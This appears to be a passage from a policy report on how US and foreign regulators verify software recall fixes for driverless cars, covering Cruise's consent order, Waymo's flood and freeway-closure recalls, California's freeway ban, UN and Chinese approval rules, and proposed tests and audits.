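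The recall also addressed only part of the original question. NHTSA had opened the investigation to determine whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall concerned what they did after a collision. The agency reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts were collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA noted that the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five, but did not say whether it should have slowed down sooner. That question would have been worth pursuing if Cruise had stayed in business.

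### The consent order

NHTSA separately complained about Cruise's honesty. On October 3, 2023, Cruise showed the agency a video of the San Francisco crash, but neither its written crash report that day nor its next one, on October 11, mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a crash report on November 3, a month after the crash.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which Cruise accepted in September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for these omissions. By the time of the order, Cruise had reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. The order was to last two years, with a possible third, and required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days on:

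- **Operations:** the number of cars and miles driven in each zip code, and whether the cars had a safety driver.
- **Software:** a summary of each material update expected to affect how the cars drove.
- **Traffic violations:** the material ones Cruise knew of, including those it had observed itself as well as actual citations.
- **Safety measures:** the measures Cruise used to judge its cars, with the thresholds for expanding or cutting back the service.

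NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60 days. Cruise also had to meet the agency every quarter, with GM present, and a court could enforce the order if Cruise broke it.

These requirements would have helped NHTSA check any software fix. With the dates of the updates, the violations and the miles driven, NHTSA could have looked for changes after each release without sending a new letter. It would also have known in advance which results Cruise considered bad enough to justify reducing its service. But the order did not provide for an outside monitor like the one in the Takata case. NHTSA and Cruise were to agree on which updates, observed violations and safety measures the reports would cover, and Cruise would supply all the figures.

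The arrangement hardly had time to operate, because the first 90-day reports on software, violations and safety measures were due around December 25, 2024, after GM had announced it would end its robotaxi business.

### A quiet period or regular disclosure

| Case | Cars with the new software | Recall filed | Case closed | NHTSA's main reasons besides that recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, gates and chains | All by December 26, 2024 | May 2025 | July 2025 | Its analysis of the data and another recall |
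| Zoox, hard braking | All by November 7, 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025 | Its analysis, including Zoox's data |
| Cruise, hard braking | Supervised cars from May 14, 2024 | August 2024 | August 2024 | Its analysis, including Cruise's data |
| Cruise, pedestrians | Supervised test cars only | November 2023 | January 2025 | Cruise had stopped operating |

In the first three cases, NHTSA closed the investigation after the new software had been in use for three to seven months. In the school bus case it opened a recall query, even though Waymo's months without a citation add up to at least as long a period. NHTSA may know of violations that never led to a citation, or it may want stronger evidence when children are at risk. The known incidents after the school bus update were also far more numerous and serious than one 2 mph collision with a barrier.

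A period without reported failures is direct evidence about the cars on the road, but only if someone would notice a failure. Gate collisions usually leave damage, and Waymo has to report them if the damage is serious enough. The absence of reports proves less for illegal school bus passes, because they leave no damage. Regular disclosure like Cruise's would help because it covers violations that the company has observed but the police have not.

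NHTSA imposed those duties on Cruise after the company left important facts out of its crash reports. It has not publicly accused Waymo of anything similar, but it may not need to, because the consent order cites the agency's general power to require reports, which doesn't depend on misconduct. NHTSA could ask Waymo for the same quarterly information, along with its school bus encounters under each software release.

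## Flooded roads and closed freeways: fixes that restrict where the cars drive

Waymo's cars kept driving around gates and chains while its engineers worked on a fix. For two other faults in 2026, the company instead began by keeping its cars away from the hazard (flooded roads in one case, closed freeway lanes in the other) and promised better software later. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction during school hours, and Waymo had refused.

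### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down without stopping. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), defines the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, the car may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. It could then lose control in the water. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

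The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo called these restrictions "additional", so it apparently already had some, which had not kept this car out of the water.

Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo defined the recalled product as those systems "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026." In effect, it treated the rules about where a car may drive as part of the product, so changing those rules could count as a remedy. By that definition, every car had the interim remedy on the day of the incident.

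NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a complete remedy. Its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), includes the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo appears not to have filed that report by early December, more than seven months after the incident.

The filing and the letter date from the first three weeks, so they can't show whether the restrictions kept cars out of floodwater in later storms. Checking that would take records of which roads flooded, when they flooded, and where the cars were. Weather controls depend on a good forecast, and maps help only if someone knows which roads are likely to flood, so neither would keep a car away from water from a main that burst on a dry day. The restrictions make encounters with floodwater rarer but don't rule them out, and a car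 that meets deep water may still drive into it.

These restrictions probably cost Waymo little money, because they apply only in some places and in bad weather. That may be one reason the final remedy has taken so long. Floods are also rare, so engineers have few real examples to work from.

### Freeway construction zones

Keeping the cars off freeways is a much bigger sacrifice. Waymo had added freeway driving only the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

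On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), doesn't give the area or length of this restriction, but by May 18 driverless Waymos were on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, and seven of them drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge."

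The April measures dealt with planned closures. In May, the cars entered from the next lane, through gaps between the cones. No incident could have exposed this weakness while the cars were off the freeway.

Waymo gave two possible causes for the 13 entries into construction zones. The software either ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone, or failed to recognize the zone. Waymo did not say how many entries had each cause. The ranking error resembles the school bus fault, and in both cases better ranking wouldn't help a car that hasn't recognized the hazard.

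On May 19, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo could find and address the root causes. The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided a week later to recall 3,871 cars.

### The return to the freeway

Waymo began installing the new software on June 16. In a letter the next day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA still described the remedy as under development. Waymo filed the details on July 2 in an amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

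According to the amended report, Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on June 25 but didn't finish installing the final software remedy across the fleet until June 29. Waymo may have allowed only updated cars to return, which would have been easy to arrange, but this isn't clear from the report.

The remedy had several parts:

- **Recognition:** the software is better at recognizing freeway construction zones.
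- **Ranking:** it gives construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards.
- **Speed:** the car slows down when it detects that it may be inside a zone.
- **Emergency vehicles:** the car responds better to them when it may be in a zone.
- **Operations:** Waymo is better at identifying planned closures in advance, and remote workers can do more to help a car that has entered one.

Three of these measures help after a car has entered a closed zone. Including them is sensible, because slowing down protects road workers even when everything else has failed. It also suggests that Waymo expected some cars to keep entering closed zones.

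The report includes no evidence that the remedy worked. It has no test results, no number of closures that updated cars had handled correctly, and no standard that the software had to meet before the cars could return. Waymo returned the cars to the freeway only nine days after it began installing the update, and it had restricted driverless freeway driving during that time. Waymo's evidence must therefore have come mainly from simulations, closed courses or cars with safety drivers.

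### Eleven more incidents and California's ban

| Dates in 2026 | Driverless freeway driving | Cars known to have entered closed zones or lanes |
|---|---|---|
| April 11–19 | Allowed | 6, in Phoenix |
| From about April 20 | Restricted for a time; area and length not public | None listed |
| May 18 | Allowed in the Bay Area | 7 |
| May 19–June 24 | Restricted | None listed |
| June 25–September 30 | Resumed | None listed |
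| October 1–November 6 | Allowed | 8 |
| November 9 | Allowed, after a change on November 6 | 3 |
| From mid-November | Halted nationwide | None listed |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the autumn figures from the new recall documents. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents.

On November 6, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins calls it a software update, but the wording fits a change to the cars' routes at least as well. If Waymo did change the routes, it was again trying to keep its cars away from closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

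The date of that incident determines whether the November 6 change had failed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5, the day before the change. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on Tuesday, November 17, places the incident in the previous week. That agrees with the recall documents, so November 9 is more likely.

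California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the order restricts both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The DMV announced the order on November 17, calling the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety."

It cited the Route 101 closure near Burlingame and an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

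DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that these incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of May 18. The department was therefore judging Waymo partly on whether its earlier measures had worked on the road. It will keep the ban in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but it has not published a standard for what counts as effective.

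Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance." Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the places affected and counts the California halt to freeway rides as the state's second that year.

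### June's defect or a new one

On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. The final remedy isn't ready, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo described the new defect more broadly than June's. The June recall concerned cars that entered construction zones and drove through them at speed. The new one concerns "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and a lane can be closed because of a crash or a fallen tree as well as construction. Wilkins attributes the quoted phrase to the DMV but links to the recall filing. The new recall also includes the sixth-generation driving system. Waymo limited the June recall to cars capable of driverless freeway driving, all of them fifth-generation, so the newer system has presumably gained that ability since.

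The two defects still overlap heavily. On November 9, cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, which is very similar to what happened on May 18. Failure to recognize the construction zone was also one of the two causes in the June filing. Waymo attributes the new incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but hasn't said publicly what was unusual about them.

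The June remedy did not eliminate the behavior, but only the cars' logs can show whether the same software error caused the incidents in May and in the autumn. Perhaps the updated software recognized the closures from May but not those from the autumn, where the cones may have been farther apart or the lighting worse. Or a later release may have reintroduced the error.

By filing a new recall, Waymo avoided having to answer this publicly, and the June recall remains 100 percent complete. But Waymo filed only ten days after the latest incident and took its cars off the freeway, a more cautious response than it made to the school bus violations.

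### Whether the June remedy helped

The 11 incidents don't prove that the June remedy was useless, because they may have followed a long period without any. The recall documents apparently list no incidents between June 25 and September 30. If the cars had entered closures at a steady rate from June 25 to November 9, the chance that all 11 incidents would fall in the last 40 of those 138 days would be about one in a million.

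That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because if one car mistakenly enters a closure, the next will probably enter it too. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, and the three entries on November 9 apparently involved one closure. If the 11 autumn incidents came from three closures, the chance of all three falling in the last 40 days would be about 2 percent. A regulator should therefore count both the cars that entered closures and the closures they entered.

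Even 2 percent is low enough to suggest that something changed around the end of September. A software release could have caused a regression, or Waymo may have greatly expanded its freeway driving. Waymo may also have started counting on October 1, in which case the summer may not have been quiet. Waymo's software release dates and weekly freeway mileage would help distinguish these explanations.

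### The recall over police hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on November 19 for a fault it had already fixed. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Apparently the software dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view.

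Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished installing the update on November 6, 13 days before it filed the recall. Like the closed-lane recall, this one appears to cover the entire driverless fleet.

Waymo could hardly have kept its cars away from intersections where officers direct traffic. Officers do this after crashes and when traffic lights fail, and nobody can predict where that will happen. The company could avoid large planned events, such as football games, but the only other reliable restriction would be to take its cars off the road.

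The software fix is fairly easy to test in a limited way. On a closed course, engineers can have someone in uniform signal a car to stop, drive a truck between them, and check whether the car waits. They can repeat this with different vehicles and longer obstructions. Good results would be decent evidence that Waymo had corrected the fault involved in the collision, but they wouldn't establish how often its cars misread an officer's gestures in ordinary traffic. Thirteen days on the road would add little, because such encounters are uncommon. Waymo has not published how many encounters there were or how the cars handled them.

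### What a restriction can prove

A restriction changes how often cars meet a hazard, while a software fix is supposed to change what they do when they meet it. The number of incidents depends on both, as in this example with assumed numbers for a fleet that meets 200 freeway closures a week:

| What Waymo does | Closures met per week | Share the cars enter | Expected incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|
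| Nothing | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Stops all freeway driving | 0 | Nothing to measure | 0 |
| Routes cars around half the closures | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Improves the software | 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 |

A complete halt is the easiest remedy in this report to verify. Waymo's location records would show any driverless car on a freeway, and any driver who saw one could report it. Verification doesn't require estimating a rate, working out the cause of each incident or waiting months for enough data. The halt also protects road workers better than any software update could.

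A month without freeway incidents while freeway driving is halted is no evidence that the software has improved, because any version would have the same record. The halt also moves some of the risk to ordinary streets, where cars that would have used a freeway now encounter more pedestrians and school buses.

The results of partial restrictions are harder to interpret. In the example, routing cars around half the closures and halving the error rate with better software both result in one incident a week, but only the better software makes a car safer at the next closure it encounters. Waymo's June remedy combined new software with better information about planned closures. If incidents fell over the summer, no one could tell from the count alone which part was responsible. Waymo would have to publish how many closures its cars encountered and how many they entered.

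Even the share of encountered closures that cars enter could mislead. Once Waymo routes its cars around planned closures, the ones they still encounter are mostly unplanned, badly marked or missing from the highway agency's list. These are probably harder to recognize, so the share that cars enter could rise even if the software has improved.

### Lifting a restriction

The software gets a better test when a restriction ends than at any time during it, but engineers should test it before the first cars return. They can set out cones on a closed course to match the ramps in Phoenix and the lanes near Burlingame. They can also drive the cars past real closures with a safety driver at the wheel. California's ban applies to the permits for deployment and driverless testing, so Waymo can presumably still test with safety drivers on the state's freeways.

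Supervised driving is a better test for this fault than it was for Cruise's, because a car plans its path before it reaches a closed lane. Even if the safety driver takes over, the logs can show whether the software was about to steer between the cones.

Road agencies schedule much of their work in advance, so Waymo could send its test cars to closures instead of waiting for them to come across closures by chance. If 20 supervised cars each passed five closures a night, they would have 300 encounters after three nights. If no car entered a closure, the rule of three would put the rate of entries below 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without an entry, or about a month. The passes would need to cover many different closures, since driving past the same cones a hundred times is nearly the same test repeated.

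Waymo could then return a few cars to the freeway in one city, and add more only if those cars met a standard it had set beforehand. Waymo could also help satisfy California by agreeing on that standard with the DMV before the tests began.

Monitoring would have to continue after that. At the assumed 200 closures a week, 14 weeks without an incident would mean 2,800 encounters and put the rate below about 1 in 930. Waymo would have had good reason to think in September that the June remedy had worked if the summer of 2026 really was free of incidents, but they began again in October.

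## Approval rules abroad and proposals for the United States

California can keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways until the company proves a fix, because the state issues the permits. European countries similarly require approval of the vehicle itself, under a system called type approval. An authority tests a design and approves it before the manufacturer may sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. An over-the-air update can change an approved design years after the sale, so European countries have had to write rules for updates.

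### Auditing the update process

The main approval rule abroad is UN Regulation 156, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) brought into force in January 2021. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, gives July 2024 as the date the regulation began to apply to all new types of mass-produced car in the EU.

The approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, sending and recording updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the system and interviews the people involved. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate for up to three years. During that time RDW, the Dutch authority, uses information from the manufacturer to keep checking and can withdraw the certificate early, according to its *Software updates*. After the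 audit, the approval authority tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also lists what a manufacturer must record for every update:

- the purpose of the update and the systems it may affect
- the software versions in each approved system before and after
- which vehicles should receive it, and whether it is compatible with them
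- whether the company asked an authority to approve it
- confirmation that it "successfully passed verification and validation procedures"

The last item is hardly more informative than the "successful validation" in Waymo's recall report. But the manufacturer must also show the authority that its validation methods are adequate and produce its records on request, so an auditor could ask what "successful" meant. However, the regulation sets no pass mark for any driving behavior, so a company with orderly procedures could still release a fix that doesn't work.

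An audited process might have caught the school bus fault before the August 2025 release. The rule requires manufacturers to have a procedure for finding how an updated system depends on other systems, and this fault came from a new prediction method interacting with an older feature. However, both were parts of the same driving system, so the rule might not have covered their interaction. Even if it had, the engineers would still have had to think of school buses when looking for problems.

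### The identification number and new approvals

Regulation 156 also introduced the RXSWIN, a software identification number. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so a car can have one RXSWIN for the software that its steering approval covers and another for its brakes. An inspector can read the RXSWINs through the car's diagnostic port.

The manufacturer has to change an RXSWIN only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number can drive differently. The manufacturer must keep a register of every software version covered by each RXSWIN. To tell whether an incident happened before or after a fix, an investigator would need both the number and the register.

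Whether an update needs approval depends on what it changes. According to UNECE, the manufacturer must assess whether the update:

- makes the information in the approval file out of date
- changes the vehicle so that earlier test results no longer cover it
- changes a function in a way that affects the approval

Waymo's November 2025 fix added no function and only changed which of two goals took priority in the software. Under these rules, the company would probably have had to go back to the authority if the original approval had included tests of stopping for school buses. Otherwise, it could have released the fix on its own judgment. This lets an urgent fix go out quickly, but the company makes the first decision about whether anyone else reviews it.

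### The UN's new rules for automated driving

Regulation 156 covers how a company updates software, but not how well a driverless car drives. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two rules that cover driving. Regulation 185 is for countries in the type approval treaty, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a separate agreement that includes the United States and China.

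Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, which gives them until the end of January 2027 to object, and it will be adopted then unless more than a fifth of them do. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit that timetable.)

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case and a device in each car that records safety data. They must also monitor their cars in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this means investigating safety-relevant occurrences, reporting them to the authority and using the results to revise their list of hazards. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules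 depend more on these duties than on tests with strict pass criteria.

This approach would partly suit the school bus problem because the rules require a driverless car to obey traffic law. An illegal pass therefore contradicts the safety case even if nobody is hurt. After the December 2025 pass in Austin, Waymo would have had to explain to an authority why its safety case still held, instead of waiting for NHTSA to ask.

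The authority might not have heard about every pass. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless cars, describes reporting thresholds based on injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that must be towed. An illegal pass without a collision meets neither threshold. The periodic reports might include such passes, depending on how the authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so there is time to add these passes to the reporting requirements.

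### China's assessment of recall remedies

China supervises over-the-air updates through filing requirements and its recall law. Under a February 2025 joint notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator, manufacturers must file updates with the authorities before sending them, and may not use an update to hide a defect. If an update is meant to remove a defect, the manufacturer must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. Under a November 2020 notice from that regulator, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles again if the update doesn't remove the defect or creates a new one.

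China's general recall regulation, in force since 2013, also instructs the regulator to organize experts with no interest in the manufacturer to assess how well the remedy has removed the defect. Nobody routinely makes such assessments in the United States.

The Chinese duty is a good model in principle, but experts assessing the school bus fix would have needed Waymo's logs, its encounter counts and several months of driving. With only the test report and a list of updated cars, they would have known little more than NHTSA did in December 2025.

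China is also writing its own approval rule for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### What could change in the United States

Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its own law, even though American officials helped write it. The 1998 agreement only commits members to consider adopting the text. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with US standards and how it would affect innovation. The answers could inform later American rules.

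Requiring safety cases through a federal vehicle safety standard faces a legal obstacle. These standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it complies, but a safety case is an argument that someone has to judge. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead require safety cases through an ordinary regulation on documents and reporting, then audit them after the cars are on the road. That would be much weaker than approval before release, but it would give NHTSA a written account of how the company had planned to prove its fix, which the agency lacked in the school bus recall.

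In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program called AV STEP, in which participating companies would have independent assessors examine their safety processes. The Alliance quotes the agency's admission in that proposal that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards for driverless cars "do not yet exist." This is a fair reason not to write a general standard for driverless cars, but a weaker reason not to set one for a single behavior such as stopping for a school bus, where the correct response is usually obvious.

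NHTSA, by contrast, sought comments in March 2026 on continuing its incident reports (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), and has since asked the White House budget office to approve them for another three years. It describes the new version as streamlined and more focused on "safety critical information". Fewer trivial reports will save time, but the reports would still leave out illegal school bus passes that don't end in a crash.

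Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, it would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over driverless cars and aim to replace the mix of state rules with a federal framework. Whether this would make fixes easier to check depends on how it divided powers between NHTSA and the states. If Congress removed California's power to restrict permits without giving NHTSA an equivalent, regulators would have less power to act when a fix fails than they have now.

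States have been adding their own powers. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to obtain state authorization for commercial driverless services, and lets the state's motor vehicle department restrict or suspend that authorization if the cars endanger the public. The department could therefore order the pause that Austin's school district could only request. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices should produce a better record of violations than tickets sent to the car's owner, though an officer still has to see the violation.

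### Recall law for software that keeps changing

St-Pierre reported that Waymo called for more discussion of recall procedures. The call included no specific proposal, so it could support anything from fewer recalls to a better kind of recall.

The Alliance's letter is about the UN rules and not recalls, but it gives the industry's reasons for resisting more paperwork around updates:

Extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow improvement, especially for companies that update their cars continuously. Approval before release could take months, and the UN rules set no deadline for a decision.

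Both companies and the government would face costs. Companies already follow international safety standards and report to NHTSA in several ways, but they would have to rearrange that work to fit a new format. The government would have to hire or train people who can assess it.

A safety case contains confidential information about design choices, test methods and the causes of failures. Each additional reviewer could leak this information, or use what they learned from one company when judging another.

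**Lawsuits.** American courts let plaintiffs demand internal documents. The Alliance wants protection against the use of a company's safety analyses as admissions in court.

Engineers who expect a lawyer to read their analysis may write less candidly, but regulators need a candid analysis to find out why a fix failed. Congress could protect the analysis from use in lawsuits while still requiring the company to publish the results, such as how many school buses its cars passed.

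The point about speed is much stronger for safety fixes than for other updates. Assuming 3,000 encounters a week and 1 illegal pass per 1,300 encounters, delaying a perfect fix four weeks for review would allow about nine more illegal passes. Delaying a new feature that long costs the company money but usually doesn't endanger anyone. The release that caused the school bus fault was an ordinary one, and delaying it would have done no obvious harm.

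One possible reform is to keep a software recall open instead of treating it as complete once every car has the update. The company could release a fix immediately, then add dated reports to the same recall as it changed the software and collected evidence. Waymo did part of this in its June 2026 freeway recall by amending the report to describe the final remedy. Under this reform, Waymo would not need a new filing for every improvement, and NHTSA would get the history it now has to request by letter.

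### A school bus test with a pass mark

Missy Cummings, the robotics researcher who criticized Waymo's use of parking-lot data, wants driverless cars kept off the road during school hours until they pass tests on a school bus course. NHTSA or a state could run such a course with real buses, actors in place of children, and other vehicles that block the view.

The difficulty is choosing the pass mark. Suppose the old software illegally passes 1 in 1,300 school buses and a good fix reduces that to 1 in 10,000. The table gives the chance that each version would pass the test if every run were independent and as difficult as an average encounter on the road.

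| Test runs | Illegal passes allowed | Chance that the old software passes | Chance that the good fix passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 79% | 97% |
| 3,900 | 0 | 5% | 68% |
| 6,200 | 1 | 5% | 87% |
| 8,200 | 2 | 5% | 95% |

The faulty software would usually pass a test with 300 runs. Requiring a perfect score over 3,900 runs would stop the faulty software but also reject the good fix about a third of the time. The last test separates the two well, but it would be awkward to explain to parents because a car could illegally pass two buses and still be approved.

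Even 8,200 runs are feasible. If each took three minutes, five buses running at the same time for eight hours a day would finish them in a little over ten days, which is expensive for a school district but not for Waymo.

Engineers could need far fewer runs if they recreated the conditions in which the old software failed most often. If it failed one time in ten when a car was waiting in front of a bus that seemed about to pull out, 29 clean runs would show with 95 percent confidence that the new software failed less often in those conditions. Engineers should also run the same test on the old software to confirm that the conditions trigger the fault. This would be a good test of the November fix, but it would miss cases in which cars passed buses for other reasons.

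The worst problem is that companies can train for a test. Even without meaning to cheat, engineers who know the course will practice on it, and the software may learn that course better than it learns school buses in general. The tester could reduce this problem by drawing scenarios at random from a large collection and keeping some of them secret. The course should include city buses, because software that stopped for every large yellow or white vehicle would do very well on school buses but badly in traffic. It should also include remote assistance, with the usual staff answering questions and no warning that a test is under way.

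The Alliance objects to similar confirmatory tests in the UN rules. It argues that the scenarios are vague, the tests may repeat what the manufacturer has already done, and outside testers may not be able to cover the full range of traffic. The last objection is persuasive for approving a whole driving system, but less so for testing one behavior that the company has already told NHTSA it fixed.

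A test course can't reproduce every street, so a fix that passes should still be checked further. The course would work best as a minimum requirement that catches bad fixes before they reach the public.

### Keeping the cars off the road at school hours

A ban during school hours would protect children immediately and, like the freeway halt, would be easy to verify. It would also give the company a strong reason to finish the repair and take the test. In November 2025, Waymo could refuse Austin's request without legal consequences, and it faced no deadline except the one it had set itself.

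A ban during the hours that Austin's school district requested would make the service much less useful to commuters. Some of them would travel with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses illegally and may crash more often. If Waymo's cars are as much safer overall as the company says, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody knows whether it would, because collisions during illegal passes are so rare that the ban's benefit is hard to estimate.

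A ban would also stop the collection of road data, so the test would have to be good enough to justify returning the first few cars to the road. After that, road data could replace the test as evidence. During the ban, cars with safety drivers could still encounter buses if the driver was ready to brake as soon as the car began to move.

Koopman's narrower restriction, keeping the cars away from bus stops at their scheduled times, would disrupt service much less. It depends on accurate schedules, though, and buses can run late. It would still make sense as the default response when a company knows of a fault and hasn't finished installing the fix. A citywide ban is easier to justify once an updated car has passed a loading bus, as one had by December 1.

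### Publishing encounter rates

Each quarter, Waymo could publish how many times its cars met a school bus they had to stop for and how many times they illegally passed one, broken down by software release. Its logs presumably already contain most of this information, so the cost would be small. These figures would settle most arguments about whether a larger fleet or worse driving explains the violation counts.

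Confidentiality is a weak objection here. The Alliance's concerns are mainly about designs, test methods and causes, and a count of school buses reveals none of those. The count would show roughly how much Waymo drives in each city, which might interest a competitor, but Waymo could report national totals to the public and city totals to NHTSA.

NHTSA would need to set a standard definition of an encounter, so that a company couldn't improve its rate by counting buses its cars didn't have to stop for. Someone would also have to check the count against school bus video to find buses the software missed. Without that check, publishing the rates could make matters worse, because a precise figure that nobody can test is more convincing than it should be.

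Changes in small counts can also mislead. If violations rose from two in one quarter to four in the next, a reporter could accurately write that they had doubled, though chance would easily explain the increase. Waymo should therefore publish the counts as well as the rates.

### Outside audit

An auditor could examine the evidence without making it public. For the school bus recall, the auditor would need to check whether the old software failed the tests that the new software passed, whether Waymo set the pass criteria before it saw the results, and whether it sorted the illegal passes correctly when it attributed only 12 citations to the recalled fault. A small team with access to the logs could probably do this in weeks.

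That is a much smaller task than the audits in the UN rules, which cover a company's whole safety organization. The Alliance complains that those rules don't specify the auditors' qualifications, how often audits must take place or who is responsible if an approved car turns out to be unsafe. The Alliance would also allow reviewers from inside the company, as long as they don't review their own team's work. Waymo already has such reviewers and still released the fix. Even honest internal reviewers may share the assumptions of the engineers whose work they check.

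Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. NHTSA could choose the auditor and have the company pay, with a confidentiality agreement and a short public summary. Qualified people who have never worked for Waymo or a competitor may be scarce, which is another reason to keep the audit narrow.

The industry may be more open to this than it sounds. The Alliance suggests auditing a manufacturer's test process and results as a less burdensome alternative to government tests. For a recall, such an audit would be much better than accepting the company's word.

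### Monitoring later releases

To guard against regressions, a regulator could require the company to report when a later software version does worse on any school bus test than the version the regulator approved. Most of these tests could run automatically in simulation, so the added cost per release would be modest. If each recall added permanent tests, the set would keep growing, but engineers usually want to keep such tests anyway.

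NHTSA would also need to decide when the monitoring could end. Time alone is a poor measure, because a summer without school provides no data on encounters with school buses. The agency could instead require a set number of encounters, such as 30,000, spread over at least three major software releases and one full school year. At 3,000 encounters a week, Waymo would reach 30,000 in about ten school weeks, but the other conditions would keep the recall open long enough to catch a regression like the one in August 2025.

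A company might bundle its changes into fewer, larger releases to avoid repeated reports, but small releases are easier to test and reverse. To discourage bundling, NHTSA could let companies release fixes immediately and submit test results a few days later, with a full report required only when a result got worse. Regulation 156 works somewhat like this, since the company records every update but seeks approval only for those that affect what the authority approved.
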